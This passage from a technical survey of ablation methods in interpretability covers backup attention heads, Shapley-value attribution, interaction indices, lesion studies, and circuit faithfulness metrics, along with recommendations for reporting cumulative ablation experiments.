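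Two of the eight backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7, can't be taking over for the name movers in the way the word "backup" suggests. They are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and in the layer before 10.0, so they receive no input from any of the three, and their outputs are the same whether the name movers are on or off. Their effects can change only through later components or the final normalisation.

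Heads 10.1 and 10.10 could respond to 9.6 and 9.9, so something else must explain their lack of growth. They may never have been backups in this sense. Wang and colleagues selected heads by the size of their direct effect after the knockout, not by how much it had grown, so they could have included a head that helps equally with or without the knockout. With the name movers off, ablating 10.10 still causes a drop of about 0.10, nearly the same as with them on.

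The measurements also differ. Wang and colleagues measured direct effects, with the other attention heads held fixed, while Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues measured total effects, letting everything downstream respond. After the removal, head 10.10 might write the name more strongly, and a later head such as 11.10 might then suppress the name more. In that case, the direct effect of 10.10 would grow, but its total effect might not.

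Gong and colleagues' measure differs from both because it covers the whole vocabulary. For every documented backup, less than 1% of the effect they measured was in the difference between the two names. A head that began promoting both "Mary" and "John" could therefore rise in the CoAx ranking without changing the logit difference.

The replacement values may also matter. Gong and colleagues set the name movers' outputs to zero, while Wang and colleagues replaced them with an average over prompts with unrelated names. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues used the output from one such prompt, so the name movers still wrote a name, but the wrong one. If a later head copies a name only when no other head has done so, zeroing the name movers would trigger it, but a wrong name might not. This would fit with Ahmad and colleagues finding no response in head 10.1 when they exchanged the two names.

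Until someone distinguishes between these explanations, the ROC-AUC of 0.941 measures agreement with a list that may include several heads that aren't backups. If those are the heads CoAx leaves out of its top eight, the omissions count in its favour.

Separating these explanations would take little computing. For each of the three replacement values, the experimenter would ablate the name movers alone, then each of the eight heads with the name movers intact, then each head with the name movers ablated. Including the intact run, this makes 52 evaluations on one set of prompts, and the same runs give each head's direct contribution. If 10.1 and 10.10 grow only under zero ablation, the replacement value explains the disagreement. If their direct contributions grow under all three values but their total effects don't, later components are cancelling the response.

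## Averaging over orders with Shapley values

The searches for backup components compare a component's effect in a few chosen states of the model. The Shapley value instead averages the component's marginal effect over every possible order of removal, so the result doesn't depend on any one order. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players divide what they earn together. In an ablation experiment, the components are the players, and the Shapley value divides the model's score among them.

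### The definition

Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, define a player's value as its average marginal contribution over all orders of the players. For n components, there are n! orders, but many of them pass through the same sets, so the average simplifies to a sum over sets:

φ(c) = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [V(S ∪ {c}) − V(S)]

Here S runs over all sets of components that don't include c, and V(S) is the score with only the components in S on. The factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the components in S are still on right after c is turned off. For each size of S, these shares add up to 1/n.

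In the three-component model, the table of six orders already contains every marginal effect needed:

| Component | Marginal effects in the six orders | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| A (primary) | 1, 1, 3, 3, 1, 3 | 2 |
| B (backup) | 2, 2, 0, 0, 2, 0 | 1 |
| N (opposing) | −1, −1, −1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 |

Shapley proved that this is the only way to divide the score that has all four of these properties:

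- **Null player:** a component that never changes the score gets 0.
- **Symmetry:** two components that would change the score equally in every state get the same value.
- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the intact score minus the fully ablated score.
- **Linearity:** if the score is the sum of two other scores, each component's value is the sum of its values for those two.

Unlike Shapley values, single effects do not satisfy efficiency. In the example, the Shapley values add up to 2, the intact score, but the single effects (1, 0 and −1) add up to 0.

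Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, describe the extreme case, in which two components do the same job and either is enough. Both then have a single effect of 0, but their Shapley values are equal and positive. They also state that single effects can't be Shapley values outside a degenerate case. This claim is too strong, because the single effect is one of the n terms in the average, and the other terms equal it whenever the components contribute separately.

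### Two models with the same values

Suppose a second model has three independent components that add 2, 1 and −1 to the score. Each component's marginal effect is the same in every order, so the Shapley values are 2, 1 and −1. These are identical to the first model's values, even though the second model has no backup.

| Ablated | Score with a backup | Score with independent components |
|---|---|---|
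| none | 2 | 2 |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| N | 3 | 3 |
| A, B | −1 | −1 |
| A, N | 2 | 1 |
| B, N | 3 | 2 |
| A, B, N | 0 | 0 |

The reason is that Shapley values divide every interaction equally among its members. An interaction counts towards whichever member goes last, and in a random order each member is equally likely to go last. In terms of the interactions I(T) defined earlier for losses:

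φ(c) = single effect of c + Σ I(T) / |T|

The sum covers every set T of two or more components that includes c. In the first model, A gets 1 + 2/2 = 2 and B gets 0 + 2/2 = 1. A Shapley value of 2 can therefore come from a component that always contributes 2, or from one that contributes 1 on its own and gets half of an interaction of 2.

The two models differ only when exactly one of A and B is on, and the model with the backup then scores 1 higher. Removing the first of the pair raises this difference from 0 to 1, and removing the second returns it to 0. Each component is removed first in half of the orders and second in the other half, so the two changes cancel in its average.

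Ghorbani and Zou argue that Shapley values take interactions into account. Their example is similar, with two neurons that help when both are on or both are off, and do harm when only one is on. But if the neurons have no other effect, both Shapley values are exactly 0, the same as for neurons that never affect anything.

Shapley values can also predict a partly ablated model's score poorly. In the model with a backup, adding up the values of the active components gives the wrong score in four of the eight states. Butler and colleagues cite earlier work on input features in which such predictions were worse than guessing the average score every time. An additive model fitted directly to the sampled scores did better.

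### Estimating the values

With 144 heads, the number of orders has 250 digits, so an experimenter has to sample. The standard procedure is simple:

1. Shuffle the components and remove them in that order, recording every marginal effect.
2. Repeat with new shuffles.
3. Average each component's marginal effects.

Each order gives one marginal effect for every component. Hoeffding's inequality, which Rozemberczki and colleagues credit Maleki and colleagues (2013) with applying to this problem, gives a number of orders that is always enough:

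number of orders ≥ R² × ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

R is the range that the marginal effects can span, ε is the acceptable error, and δ is the acceptable probability of exceeding that error. For a range of 1 and an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence, this gives 738 orders. In GPT-2 small, that is roughly 106,000 evaluations, compared with 144 for the single effects. This guarantee applies to one head at a time, and extending it to all 144 heads at once takes 1,732 orders, or about 249,000 evaluations.

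Halving the error requires four times as many orders. Doubling the range of the marginal effects also quadruples the number needed for the same error, and logit differences can easily span more than 1. But the bound assumes nothing about the marginal effects except their range. If a pilot run shows that a head's effects have a standard deviation of 0.2, the usual normal approximation gives an error of 0.05 after about 62 orders. Neither calculation includes the error from using a limited number of prompts.

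An easy way to improve the estimate is to run each sampled order backwards as well. Rozemberczki and colleagues list this among several ways to reduce the variance. It works well for backups because each component of a pair comes before the other in one order and after it in the reverse. In the example, the order A, N, B gives effects of 1 for A and 2 for B, and the reverse gives 3 and 0. The averages are exactly 2 and 1. If a model has no interactions among more than two components, averaging one order with its reverse gives every Shapley value exactly. If these averages differ between sampled orders by more than the measurement noise, the model must have larger interactions.

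Ghorbani and Zou add two shortcuts. The first is truncation, which abandons an order once the score falls below a threshold and records 0 for every component not yet removed. This made their estimates nearly ten times faster. Truncation assumes that the score won't recover after that point, so it can miss the recoveries that a cumulative ablation is supposed to detect. In the three-component model with a threshold of 0.5, the orders A, B, N and B, A, N would stop at a score of −1, before N is removed. The estimate for N would then be −0.67 instead of −1, and the values would no longer add up to 2.

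The other shortcut treats the search for important components as a multi-armed bandit, the problem of finding the best slot machines in as few pulls as possible. The experimenter chooses how many top components to find, k, and keeps a confidence interval for each component's value. After each round, only components whose interval contains the k-th largest estimate need more samples, because the others are already clearly in or out of the top k. In an image network with 2,976 filters, most filters needed fewer than 10,000 samples this way, compared with around 100,000 under plain sampling. The values from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.988.

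### What the early experiments found

Ghorbani and Zou (2020) applied this method to Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters. They calculated the values on half of the ImageNet validation images and kept the other half for testing. Removing the ten filters with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy. Achieving the same drop with a gradient-based ranking required removing about twice as many filters.

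They also calculated Shapley values for recognising single classes, such as zebras. For the four classes they show, removing filters in order of these values lowered recognition of the class faster than removing them in order of their individual effects.

Harmful components get negative values, so the method can also find components worth removing. Ghorbani and Zou removed the filters with the most negative values from a network that classified faces by gender, without retraining it. This raised accuracy on the faces of Black women from 54.7% to 81.9%, while accuracy on the original data fell only slightly.

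*Shapley Head Pruning* (Held and Yang, 2022) applied the method to attention heads. Held and Yang trained XLM-R, a multilingual transformer with 144 heads, on English examples of two tasks and tested it in other languages. They wanted to find heads that hurt performance in a particular language, so they stopped sampling a head once its value was clearly above 0. They then removed every head whose value was clearly below 0, without changing any weights.

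On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, this meant removing between 4 and 9 heads, depending on the language. Accuracy rose in all 15 languages, and the increase was significant in 12. One head helped in Swahili but did harm in the other 14 languages, a difference that averaging its value over languages would have hidden.

The largest gain was in labelling parts of speech in Chinese, where removing 18 heads raised accuracy from 50.2% to 62.6%. The paper gives this as a 24.7% gain, which is a relative figure. Removing 18 random heads also raised accuracy, to 55.3%, so about two fifths of the gain came from removing heads at all, and the rest from choosing them by Shapley value.

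Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, applied Shapley analysis to a much larger language model, Mixtral. Its MLP layers consist of separate "experts", and the model uses only some of them for each token. Sampling 1,000 orders of its 256 experts took nearly nine days on one GPU, or about three seconds per removal. Dixit and colleagues also note that individual Shapley values don't reveal redundancy.

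Some rankings use SHAP, a family of Shapley approximations that people mostly apply to a model's inputs. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated SHAP values for a separate classifier that predicts from a language model's attention patterns whether its next token will be correct. The study then zeroed up to 800 of the language model's heads in order of these values. The values measure how useful each head's attention pattern is for predicting errors. They are calculated without ablating any of the language model's heads, so the later ablation is a separate test of the ranking.

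### Lesion studies

Neuroscientists faced this problem before interpretability researchers did: damage to one brain region can hide or even reverse the effect of damage to another. Keinan et al. (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which estimates each region's contribution from experiments that disable several regions at once. The method is still used to study patients. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* (2025) divides the brain into 150 regions plus a remainder and treats each as a player.

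In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) tested the method on a network small enough to understand completely. It had 19 neurons and averaged 337 points in the arcade game Space Invaders, compared with 148 for random play. They lesioned its neurons and connections one at a time, then in combinations drawn from 1,000 random orders.

One output neuron made the player do nothing when it was active, and an inhibitory connection from this neuron to itself normally suppressed it. Cutting that connection did more damage than cutting any other, because the neuron became overactive and the player froze. Cutting the input that drove the neuron had no effect in the intact network. But when both the input and the inhibitory connection were cut, the score recovered, because there was no longer any overactivity to suppress. This is a real recovery in a network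 with fixed weights, and lesioning one connection at a time can't reveal it. Shapley analysis gave the driving input a negative value, because the input does harm in every state where the inhibitory connection is missing.

The results for whole neurons are harder to use. The "do nothing" neuron had the highest Shapley value, but removing it from the intact network barely changed the score, so removing it would not stop the network from playing.

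### Objections to the average

That last result illustrates the general objection that most of the average comes from badly damaged models. The Shapley value gives equal weight to every number of removed components, so with 144 heads, half the weight in a head's value falls on states in which at least 72 others are already off. In the random orders that Stöhr and colleagues ran on Gemma3-4B, the behaviour had typically disappeared after 91 of 272 heads, so two thirds of the marginal effects in such an order are measured on a model that can no longer do the task.

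One option is to sample only the early part of each order. Held and Yang stop when fewer than half of the heads remain, to concentrate on states close to the full network. The resulting values are easier to relate to the working model, but they are no longer Shapley values and don't add up to the intact model's score. They also leave out backups that matter only after many heads have been removed.

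Another objection is that components that back each other up share the credit, so each looks minor. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* compares them to an orchestra's string players, who each have a small value because the others cover for a missing player, but whose values can add up to a large total.

The total can also be tiny. Suppose a behaviour needs 100 essential components and at least one of two backups, x and y. Removing x makes a difference only if y is already off and every essential component is still on, so y must be removed first and x second. This happens in one in every 10,302 orders, so x has a value of about 0.0001, as does y. Each essential component has a value of about 0.01, a hundred times as much, even though ablating x and y together destroys the behaviour as completely as ablating an essential component.

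Deutscher, Meilijson and colleagues (2008), in *Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?*, found this pattern in a computer model of yeast metabolism with 619 genes. Knocking out one gene at a time identified 131 genes that contribute to growth, while Shapley analysis identified 215. But the 101 essential genes had 94.8% of the total value, leaving about 5% for the rest. Ghorbani and Zou saw a similar effect with dropout, which encourages redundancy. A network trained with dropout had Shapley values closer to zero than one trained without dropout.

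An experimenter who already suspects a group can solve this by treating it as a single player, so that its members are always on or off together. In the example with 100 essential components, treating x and y as one player gives the pair a value of 1/101, the same as each essential component. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend such groups for tokens. The same calculation works for heads, but it can't find the group.

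Opposing effects also cancel. A head that adds 1 to the logit difference on half of the prompts and subtracts 1 on the other half has a value of 0. Because Shapley values are linear, the value over all prompts is the average of the values on single prompts. The experimenter can therefore save the score for each prompt and calculate separate values for different kinds of prompt, with no extra runs. Dixit and colleagues calculate a separate contribution to each output, such as each token or pixel. Even on a single prompt, effects can still cancel across states of the model, as with the pair of neurons that Ghorbani and Zou describe.

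Finally, Shapley values depend on the replacement value and the metric, as all ablation effects do. The problem is worse for Shapley values because most of the runs replace many outputs at once, which pushes the model further from its normal activations. Changing the metric can also reduce a component's value to 0. If the three-component model counts as right whenever its logit difference is above 0, it is right whenever A or B is on, and the values are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for N, instead of 2, 1 and −1.

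### Keeping the information that the average loses

The sampled orders contain much of the information lost in averaging, so an experimenter should report at least the spread of each component's marginal effects along with their mean. The standard deviation is 1 for A and B and 0 for N in the model with a backup, and 0 for all three in the model with independent components.

A plot of the average marginal effect against the share of other components still on is more informative. Let e(q) be a component's average marginal effect when each of the others is on with probability q. Rozemberczki and colleagues describe a result by Guillermo Owen (1972) that the Shapley value is the area under e(q) from q = 0 to q = 1. For A, the effect is 3 when B is off and 1 when B is on, so e(q) = 3 − 2q and the area is 2. An independent component worth 2 has the same Shapley value, but its line is flat.

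The right end of the line is the single effect, and the left end is the effect of removing the component last. Computing both effects for all of GPT-2 small's heads takes only 290 evaluations, including the intact and fully ablated scores.

| Component | Effect when removed first | Effect when removed last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with backup B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| N | −1 | −1 | −1 |
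| An independent component worth 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One of three components, any two of which are enough | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

The last row shows the limit of this shortcut. When the model needs any two of three components, only the second removal has an effect, because the first still leaves two components and the third comes after the behaviour is already gone.

*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores heads using runs in which 75% of them are off at once, which is roughly one point on this line. It also tried shares from 12.5% to 87.5%. When more than half of the heads were off, the resulting rankings accounted for the behaviour equally well with fewer heads. This is some evidence that heavily damaged models can be informative, at least for choosing a small set of heads.

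To find out which component backs up which, the experimenter can compare the marginal effects of component B when component A was already off with those when A was still on. With many components, B tends to come later in the orders where A goes first, so more of the other components are also off. Comparing only orders in which B has the same position removes that difference.

Interaction indices do this calculation for every pair and average the interaction over the states of the other components. They differ mainly in how they weight those states. The Shapley interaction index weights each state according to how many of the other components are intact, much as the Shapley value does, while the Banzhaf index weights all states equally. For A and B, both indices are −2 when computed from scores, where a negative sign means overlap.

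Estimating these indices separately for every pair would take a lot of computation. Butler and colleagues instead fit a model made of decision trees to the scores from randomly chosen sets, then calculate all the indices from the fitted model. For 144 components, the largest samples in their comparison of methods would correspond to about 8,300 evaluations. The trees work best when interactions among many components come with interactions among fewer of the same components. They can miss a group of components that matters only as a whole.

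Aghilar and colleagues (2026) object to summarizing a pair's interaction with a single signed number. In their example, the answer depends on whether an odd number of three inputs are on. No pair has any effect without the third input. Some indices therefore give every pair a score of 0, while others spread the three-way interaction over the pairs, giving scores of ±1/4 that look like ordinary pair interactions.

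They replace the single number with three numbers for each component, calculated from its gain, which is the amount by which switching the component on raises the score:

- **Unique** = the smallest gain in any state of the other components
- **Redundant** = the gain with all the others off − the smallest gain
- **Synergistic** = the largest gain − the gain with all the others off

This split distinguishes the two models that have equal Shapley values. With the backup, A has a unique part of 1 and a redundant part of 2, while B has a unique part of 0 and a redundant part of 2. With independent components, everything is unique. The table gives the results for three of the ten heads in their IOI experiment.

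| Head | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover 9.6 | −1.214 | 1.368 | 0.038 |
| Name mover 10.0 | −0.245 | 0.010 | 1.018 |
| S-inhibition head 8.6 | 0.320 | 0.147 | 1.348 |

Head 10.0 does slight harm when the other nine heads are off but can add nearly 0.8 when certain other heads are on. This makes sense because 10.0 is a name mover, which depends on the S-inhibition heads.

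Aghilar and colleagues consider the negative unique part of head 9.6 consistent with backup behaviour, but a backup can't reduce a head's gain below 0. The gain of 9.6 falls from 0.153 to −1.214, so most of the "redundant" 1.368 measures harm that the head does in some state. They also describe heads with the same role as mainly redundant, but their results for pairs are less clear, since the average synergy among the name movers (0.272) exceeds the average redundancy (0.165).

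Using the smallest and largest gains also has a statistical drawback. Each comes from a single state, and noise makes the smallest gain look smaller and the largest look larger. Measuring only some of the states has the opposite effect, because it may miss the true extremes.

*Hedonic Neurons* (Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues, 2025) looks for whole groups of neurons instead of scoring pairs. It treats neurons in an MLP layer as players with preferences about which others to join, based on how much they achieve together. It then searches for stable groups whose joint ablation has a different effect from the sum of the effects of ablating each neuron separately. Such groups would be natural candidates for the single players described above.

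*Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD* (MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, 2023) proposes a framework for resampled ablation. GWPD, the generalized Wick product decomposition, splits the score on one prompt into the average score, a term for each component and a term for each interaction. The term for a pair is what remains after subtracting the average score and each component's own effect, which is measured while the other component's output comes from random prompts.

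GCPD, the generalized cumulant product decomposition, describes interactions averaged over prompts. For two heads X and Y, it compares two ways of resampling:

K(X, Y) = average score with both outputs from the same prompt − average score with the outputs from two unrelated prompts

Suppose two heads each detect whether a text is French, and half of the prompts are. If either head's signal is enough for a score of 1, the average score is 0.5 when both outputs come from the same prompt. When they come from different prompts, at least one is French three quarters of the time, so the average is 0.75 and K is −0.25. If a score of 1 requires both signals, the average is 0.5 for the same prompt and 0.25 for different prompts, so K is +0.25. If each signal adds half a point, K is 0.

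K is also 0 whenever the two heads' outputs vary independently across prompts, however strongly the model combines them. It therefore measures how much an interaction matters on a particular set of prompts, and ablating both heads may have a non-additive effect even when K is 0. MacLeod and colleagues consider pairwise terms easy to compute, but their sample code is probably too slow for interactions among many components.

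## Reporting redundancy

A flat stretch in an ablation curve has several possible causes, and readers need the right measurements to rule them out. The table lists what a cumulative ablation report should contain. Here, a conditional effect is the marginal effect of a component or group when another named group is already off.

| What to report | Reason |
|---|---|
| The rule behind the order, how it breaks ties, and when the experimenter chose it | The order decides which step shows the loss, so choosing it after seeing the curves means choosing the result |
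| Every measured point, including the fully ablated score | Without the floor, a return from an inverted answer looks like recovery |
| A band over several random orders, with the individual curves visible | A ranking needs something to beat, and an average can hide every rise |
| At least one adversarial order, chosen to break the claim | A favourable order can make a needed component look dispensable |
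| Single, joint and conditional effects for every group in the conclusion | A dormant backup and an idle component have the same single effect |
| Every replacement value tried, including any that gave a different answer | The replacement itself can cause a plateau or a recovery |
| Uncertainty over prompts for each difference that matters | A turn in the curve is a difference between two points, so it needs its own interval |
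| Controls matched for size and layer, and scores on other tasks | The damage may come from the number or position of the heads, or from harm to the model in general |

To test a claim that some heads are spare, the adversarial order should first remove the heads most likely to do the same job, then the supposedly spare ones. To test a claim that a behaviour depends on a few heads, it should remove those heads last. The easiest way to run this second test is to reverse the main ranking.

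### Fixing the order in advance

The way ties are broken can change a result. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of a formal proof. They compared an ordinary model with one trained with 75% of its weights held at zero. For each, they extracted a circuit and listed the ten heads with the most connections in it. The overlap between the lists (heads on both, divided by heads on either) averaged 0.666, or roughly eight shared heads out of ten. But many heads had equal scores, and the software had ordered those heads by number. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, which is less than one shared head.

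Rankings by single effect can have the same problem when the score is accuracy. On 100 prompts, a head's effect can only be a whole number of percentage points, so many heads may tie at zero. If the software keeps tied heads in their original order, the experiment removes them from the first layer to the last, and part of the curve reflects depth instead of importance.

Choosing settings after seeing the scores also improves results. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues tried 24 to 76 configurations of JuntaLearner, their trained ranking method, for each combination of model and task. On their measure of removal damage, the best configuration for each combination averaged 0.67, a single configuration per model averaged 0.65, and ranking by single effect averaged 0.64. Most of the lead over single effects therefore came from picking a configuration for each task. They report both the per-task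 and per-model results. They also ran extra repeats where the first five gave an unclear result, and warn that intervals from those cases are weaker evidence.

### A head sweep with held-out questions

*Deneb-Vritra* follows much of this standard. The model it studies, Laya, chooses among answer options that each have a name and a description. The experimenters attached the names to the wrong descriptions and counted how often the model followed the name. They ranked all 448 heads on 80 questions from two sets of options, then ablated the top heads on questions from two other sets. The ranges in the table are 95% Wilson intervals.

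| Top heads ablated | Followed the name, names moved along by one (160 questions) | Followed the name, names shuffled (80 questions) | Correct with the original names (320 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% (68–81) | 42.5% (32–53) | 90.3% |
| 5 | 66.2% (59–73) | 23.8% (16–34) | 88.8% |
| 10 | 66.9% (59–74) | 30.0% (21–41) | 87.5% |
| 20 | 65.0% (57–72) | 23.8% (16–34) | 87.2% |
| 40 | 40.6% (33–48) | 26.2% (18–37) | 74.7% |
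| 80 | 29.4% (23–37) | 31.2% (22–42) | 41.9% |

For a proportion p measured on n questions, the Wilson interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The Wilson interval never extends below 0 or above 100%, and its width is greater than zero even when the count is zero. If a model follows the name on 0 of 80 questions, the interval runs from 0 to 4.6%, whereas the simpler formula p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) gives 0 at both ends.

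The intervals don't directly test whether a curve changes direction. In the shuffled column, the rate rises from 23.8% (19 questions) at five heads to 30.0% (24 questions) at ten. Both points use the same questions, so the right test counts how many questions changed in each direction. Even if five changed one way and none changed back, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 1/16, so the rise could easily be chance.

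The last column shows whether the ablation affects more than name reading. With the top 80 heads ablated, the model follows names less often, but it also gets most ordinary questions wrong. Ablating 80 random heads leaves accuracy on those questions at 85.2%, so the top 80 must be involved in more than name reading. Zero-ablating the top ten heads gave 65.0% in the first column instead of 66.9%.

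The experimenters wrote down 12 predictions before running the experiments, and nine failed. One failed prediction was that the top ten heads would account for at least half of the summed effect and that ablating them would lower the held-out rate by at least 20 points. The heads accounted for 29%, and ablating them lowered the rate by 8 points. Because the thresholds were already written down, nobody could later describe this result as the expected concentration in a few heads. The experimenters acknowledge that no third party dated the predictions.

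The sweep stops at 80 heads, so it has no floor, and its random control averages five sets matched only in size. The sweep also doesn't measure conditional effects, although the paper calls name reading "redundant across heads and layers". If the heads back one another up, their joint effect should be larger than the sum of their single effects. But the published single effects of the top ten heads add up to about 54 percentage points on the ranking questions, while their joint effect on the held-out questions is 8. This comparison can't settle whether the heads are redundant, because the two sets of questions differ and picking the ten largest of 448 noisy effects inflates the sum. Measuring the ten heads singly and together on the held-out questions would take only 11 runs.

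### What summary scores hide

Many studies replace the curve with a single number, usually calculated from a circuit that grows instead of a set of removals that grows. The experimenter keeps the top-ranked components, ablates everything else, and rescales the score so that the floor is 0 and the intact model is 1. The result is called faithfulness, f. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate important components, point out that researchers had used faithfulness for two different purposes. Some wanted components that help with the task, and others wanted every component with a strong effect, including harmful ones. They therefore define two summaries, where k is the share of the network kept:

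- **Integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR)** = the area under f as k goes from 0 to 1. Higher is better.
- **Integrated circuit-model distance (CMD)** = the area between f and 1, so a circuit loses marks for scoring either above or below the intact model. Lower is better.

In practice, they measure f at ten sizes between 0.1% and 100% and join the points with straight lines. The benchmark measures size in connections. As *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains, including a component counts as including all its outgoing connections, so 1% of the network isn't necessarily 1% of the heads.

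Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues add a third summary, the **circuit recognition score (CRS)**:

CRS = Σ w × min(1, f) / Σ w

The weight w of each measured size is its spacing from its neighbours on a logarithmic scale, which gives small circuits more influence. Sizes up to 10% of the network contribute about a tenth of the CPR but about two thirds of the CRS. Because of the cap at 1, a circuit that overshoots the intact model scores the same as one that matches it.

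For example, the three-component model has an intact score of 2 and a floor of 0. Keeping only A gives a score of 3, so f is 1.5.

| Order in which the circuit grows | f with one, two and three components | CPR | CMD | CRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, N | 1.5, 1.5, 1 | 1.17 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| A, N, B | 1.5, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| B, N, A | 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| N, A, B | −0.5, 1, 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.37 |

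CPR is highest when the opposing component N comes last, because the circuit overshoots for longest. CMD is best when N comes straight after A, which brings the score back to the intact value. CRS is equally good for these two orders. CMD is also the same for the second and third orders, although one overshoots and the other dips.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly finding components with negative importance. Such methods rank components by absolute size, so they add strong opposing components early, which lowers f. The last row is an example, but N also comes early in the second row, where CMD is at its lowest. The penalty comes from adding N before the component whose effect it offsets.

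The choice of summary can reverse a comparison on real models too. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues compared two rankings for a grammar task in Qwen3-1.7B. The first recovered much of the behaviour with very small circuits, while the second recovered nothing until the circuit reached about 1% of the network, then overshot. The second scored better on CPR (1.01 against 0.94) and slightly better on CMD (0.05 against 0.06), but the first scored better on CRS (0.76 against 0.59).

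None of these numbers shows where a curve turns, so they can only supplement the curve. Other summaries also lose information. A one-sided threshold count doesn't distinguish an inverted answer from a removed one, and Shapley values can be identical with and without a backup.

### Removal damage and damage to other tasks

Faithfulness measures what a set can do alone. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues use two further scores for what happens when the set is off:

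kill = (intact score − score with the set off) / (intact score − fully ablated score)

net = min(1, kill) − average over other tasks of max(0, kill on that task)

Kill equals 1 minus the rescaled score of the removal curve. It is 0 if the ablation changes nothing and 1 if it does as much damage as ablating every component. For the 26 IOI heads, kill is 4.75/3.68 = 1.29, because ablating them inverts the answer. Net caps this at 1 and subtracts the average damage to other tasks, with improvements counted as 0. If the same ablation had kill scores of 0.4, 0.2, 0 and −0.4 on four other tasks, the average damage would be 0.15 and net would be 1 − 0.15 = 0.85.

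A ranking can get a high kill score by breaking something the whole model needs. In Qwen3-1.7B, one gradient-based ranking matched the best methods on kill for four of five tasks, but its net score was negative on three. It selected many of the same heads regardless of the task.

The net score depends on the comparison tasks. These included induction, and the IOI circuit contains induction heads, so ablation should damage both tasks somewhat even with a perfect ranking. Kill scores for each task are therefore more informative than the average.

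### Necessary heads that aren't sufficient

A set of components can be necessary without being sufficient, like one input of an AND gate, or sufficient without being necessary, like one input of an OR gate.

Stöhr and colleagues found a large gap between necessity and sufficiency in their three vision-language models. In the typical image set, ablating the top 0.4% to 1.0% of the heads in the language part removed more than 90% of the effect. But when they kept the top heads and ablated the rest, they had to keep between 71% and 100% of all the heads to preserve half of the effect. In Ministral3-3B, ablating seven of the 832 heads removed the behaviour, while preserving half of it required keeping at least 590.

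A reader might call this behaviour concentrated after seeing only the removal curve, or distributed after seeing only the curve for keeping a few heads. The results are consistent with a few critical heads that depend on work done throughout the network. However, keeping only a few heads means replacing hundreds of outputs with averages, which may disrupt the heads that remain. Repeating the test with replacement outputs from the image with the objects swapped would show how much of the gap comes from the replacement value.

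Which curve matters depends on the purpose. Stöhr and colleagues wanted to adjust a few heads, so they chose the necessary ones. Amplifying the signal in those heads raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 7.9 percentage points, depending on the model, and adjusting the same number of random heads didn't reproduce the gains. The adjustment mostly preserved performance on general image questions, but that doesn't show how ablating the same heads would affect it.

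The same split appears between ranking methods. One alternative to JuntaLearner learns which components to keep while ablating the rest, whereas JuntaLearner usually learns which ones to ablate. The alternative had the better faithfulness score in eight of 15 model-task combinations, but JuntaLearner's default version did better on kill in 12 and on net in 13.

### Different circuits with the same function

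A component's absence from an extracted circuit is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it, because another extraction might include it. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a simple copying task. The model sees six words, then some unrelated words, then the first five of the six again, and must produce the sixth. The extraction method removes connections between components one by one whenever doing so barely changes the output.

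Makou and colleagues varied how common the words were and extracted circuits three times for each setting, using fresh words each time. In the largest model, two circuits for equally common words shared an average of only 38.5% of the connections found in either. Yet in every model except the smallest, each circuit recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy, and removing any of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to almost zero.

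Circuits for common and rare words differed from each other slightly more than repeated circuits for the same words did, which could suggest separate mechanisms. To test this, Makou and colleagues took the connections that appeared for only one frequency group and added them to the connections shared by all groups. The added connections helped other frequency groups 81% to 97% as much as their own. The small remaining advantage was statistically significant with resampled replacement values, but not with averages, and almost vanished with zeros. The zero result is less informative for the larger models, because zero ablation brought their accuracy close to chance.

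They also checked that their tests could find separate mechanisms. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, confirmed by ablation that six of them used different components for each rule, and found that the tests detected the difference. A similar check would help in studies of redundancy, but the test model needs to contain backups. Models compiled from computer programs are commonly used as tests because the answers are known, but they often contain no interactions. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues examined 129 of these models and found that in 99 of them the gap between noising and denoising was essentially zero for every component.

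Random baselines need the same scrutiny. Every circuit that Makou and colleagues extracted beat 100 random sets of connections of the same size, but this test is easy to pass because randomly scattered connections may not form a usable path. The overlap of 0.78 to 0.80 between Sheng and Fu's repeated extractions from one model is weak evidence of reliability, because random sets of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77.

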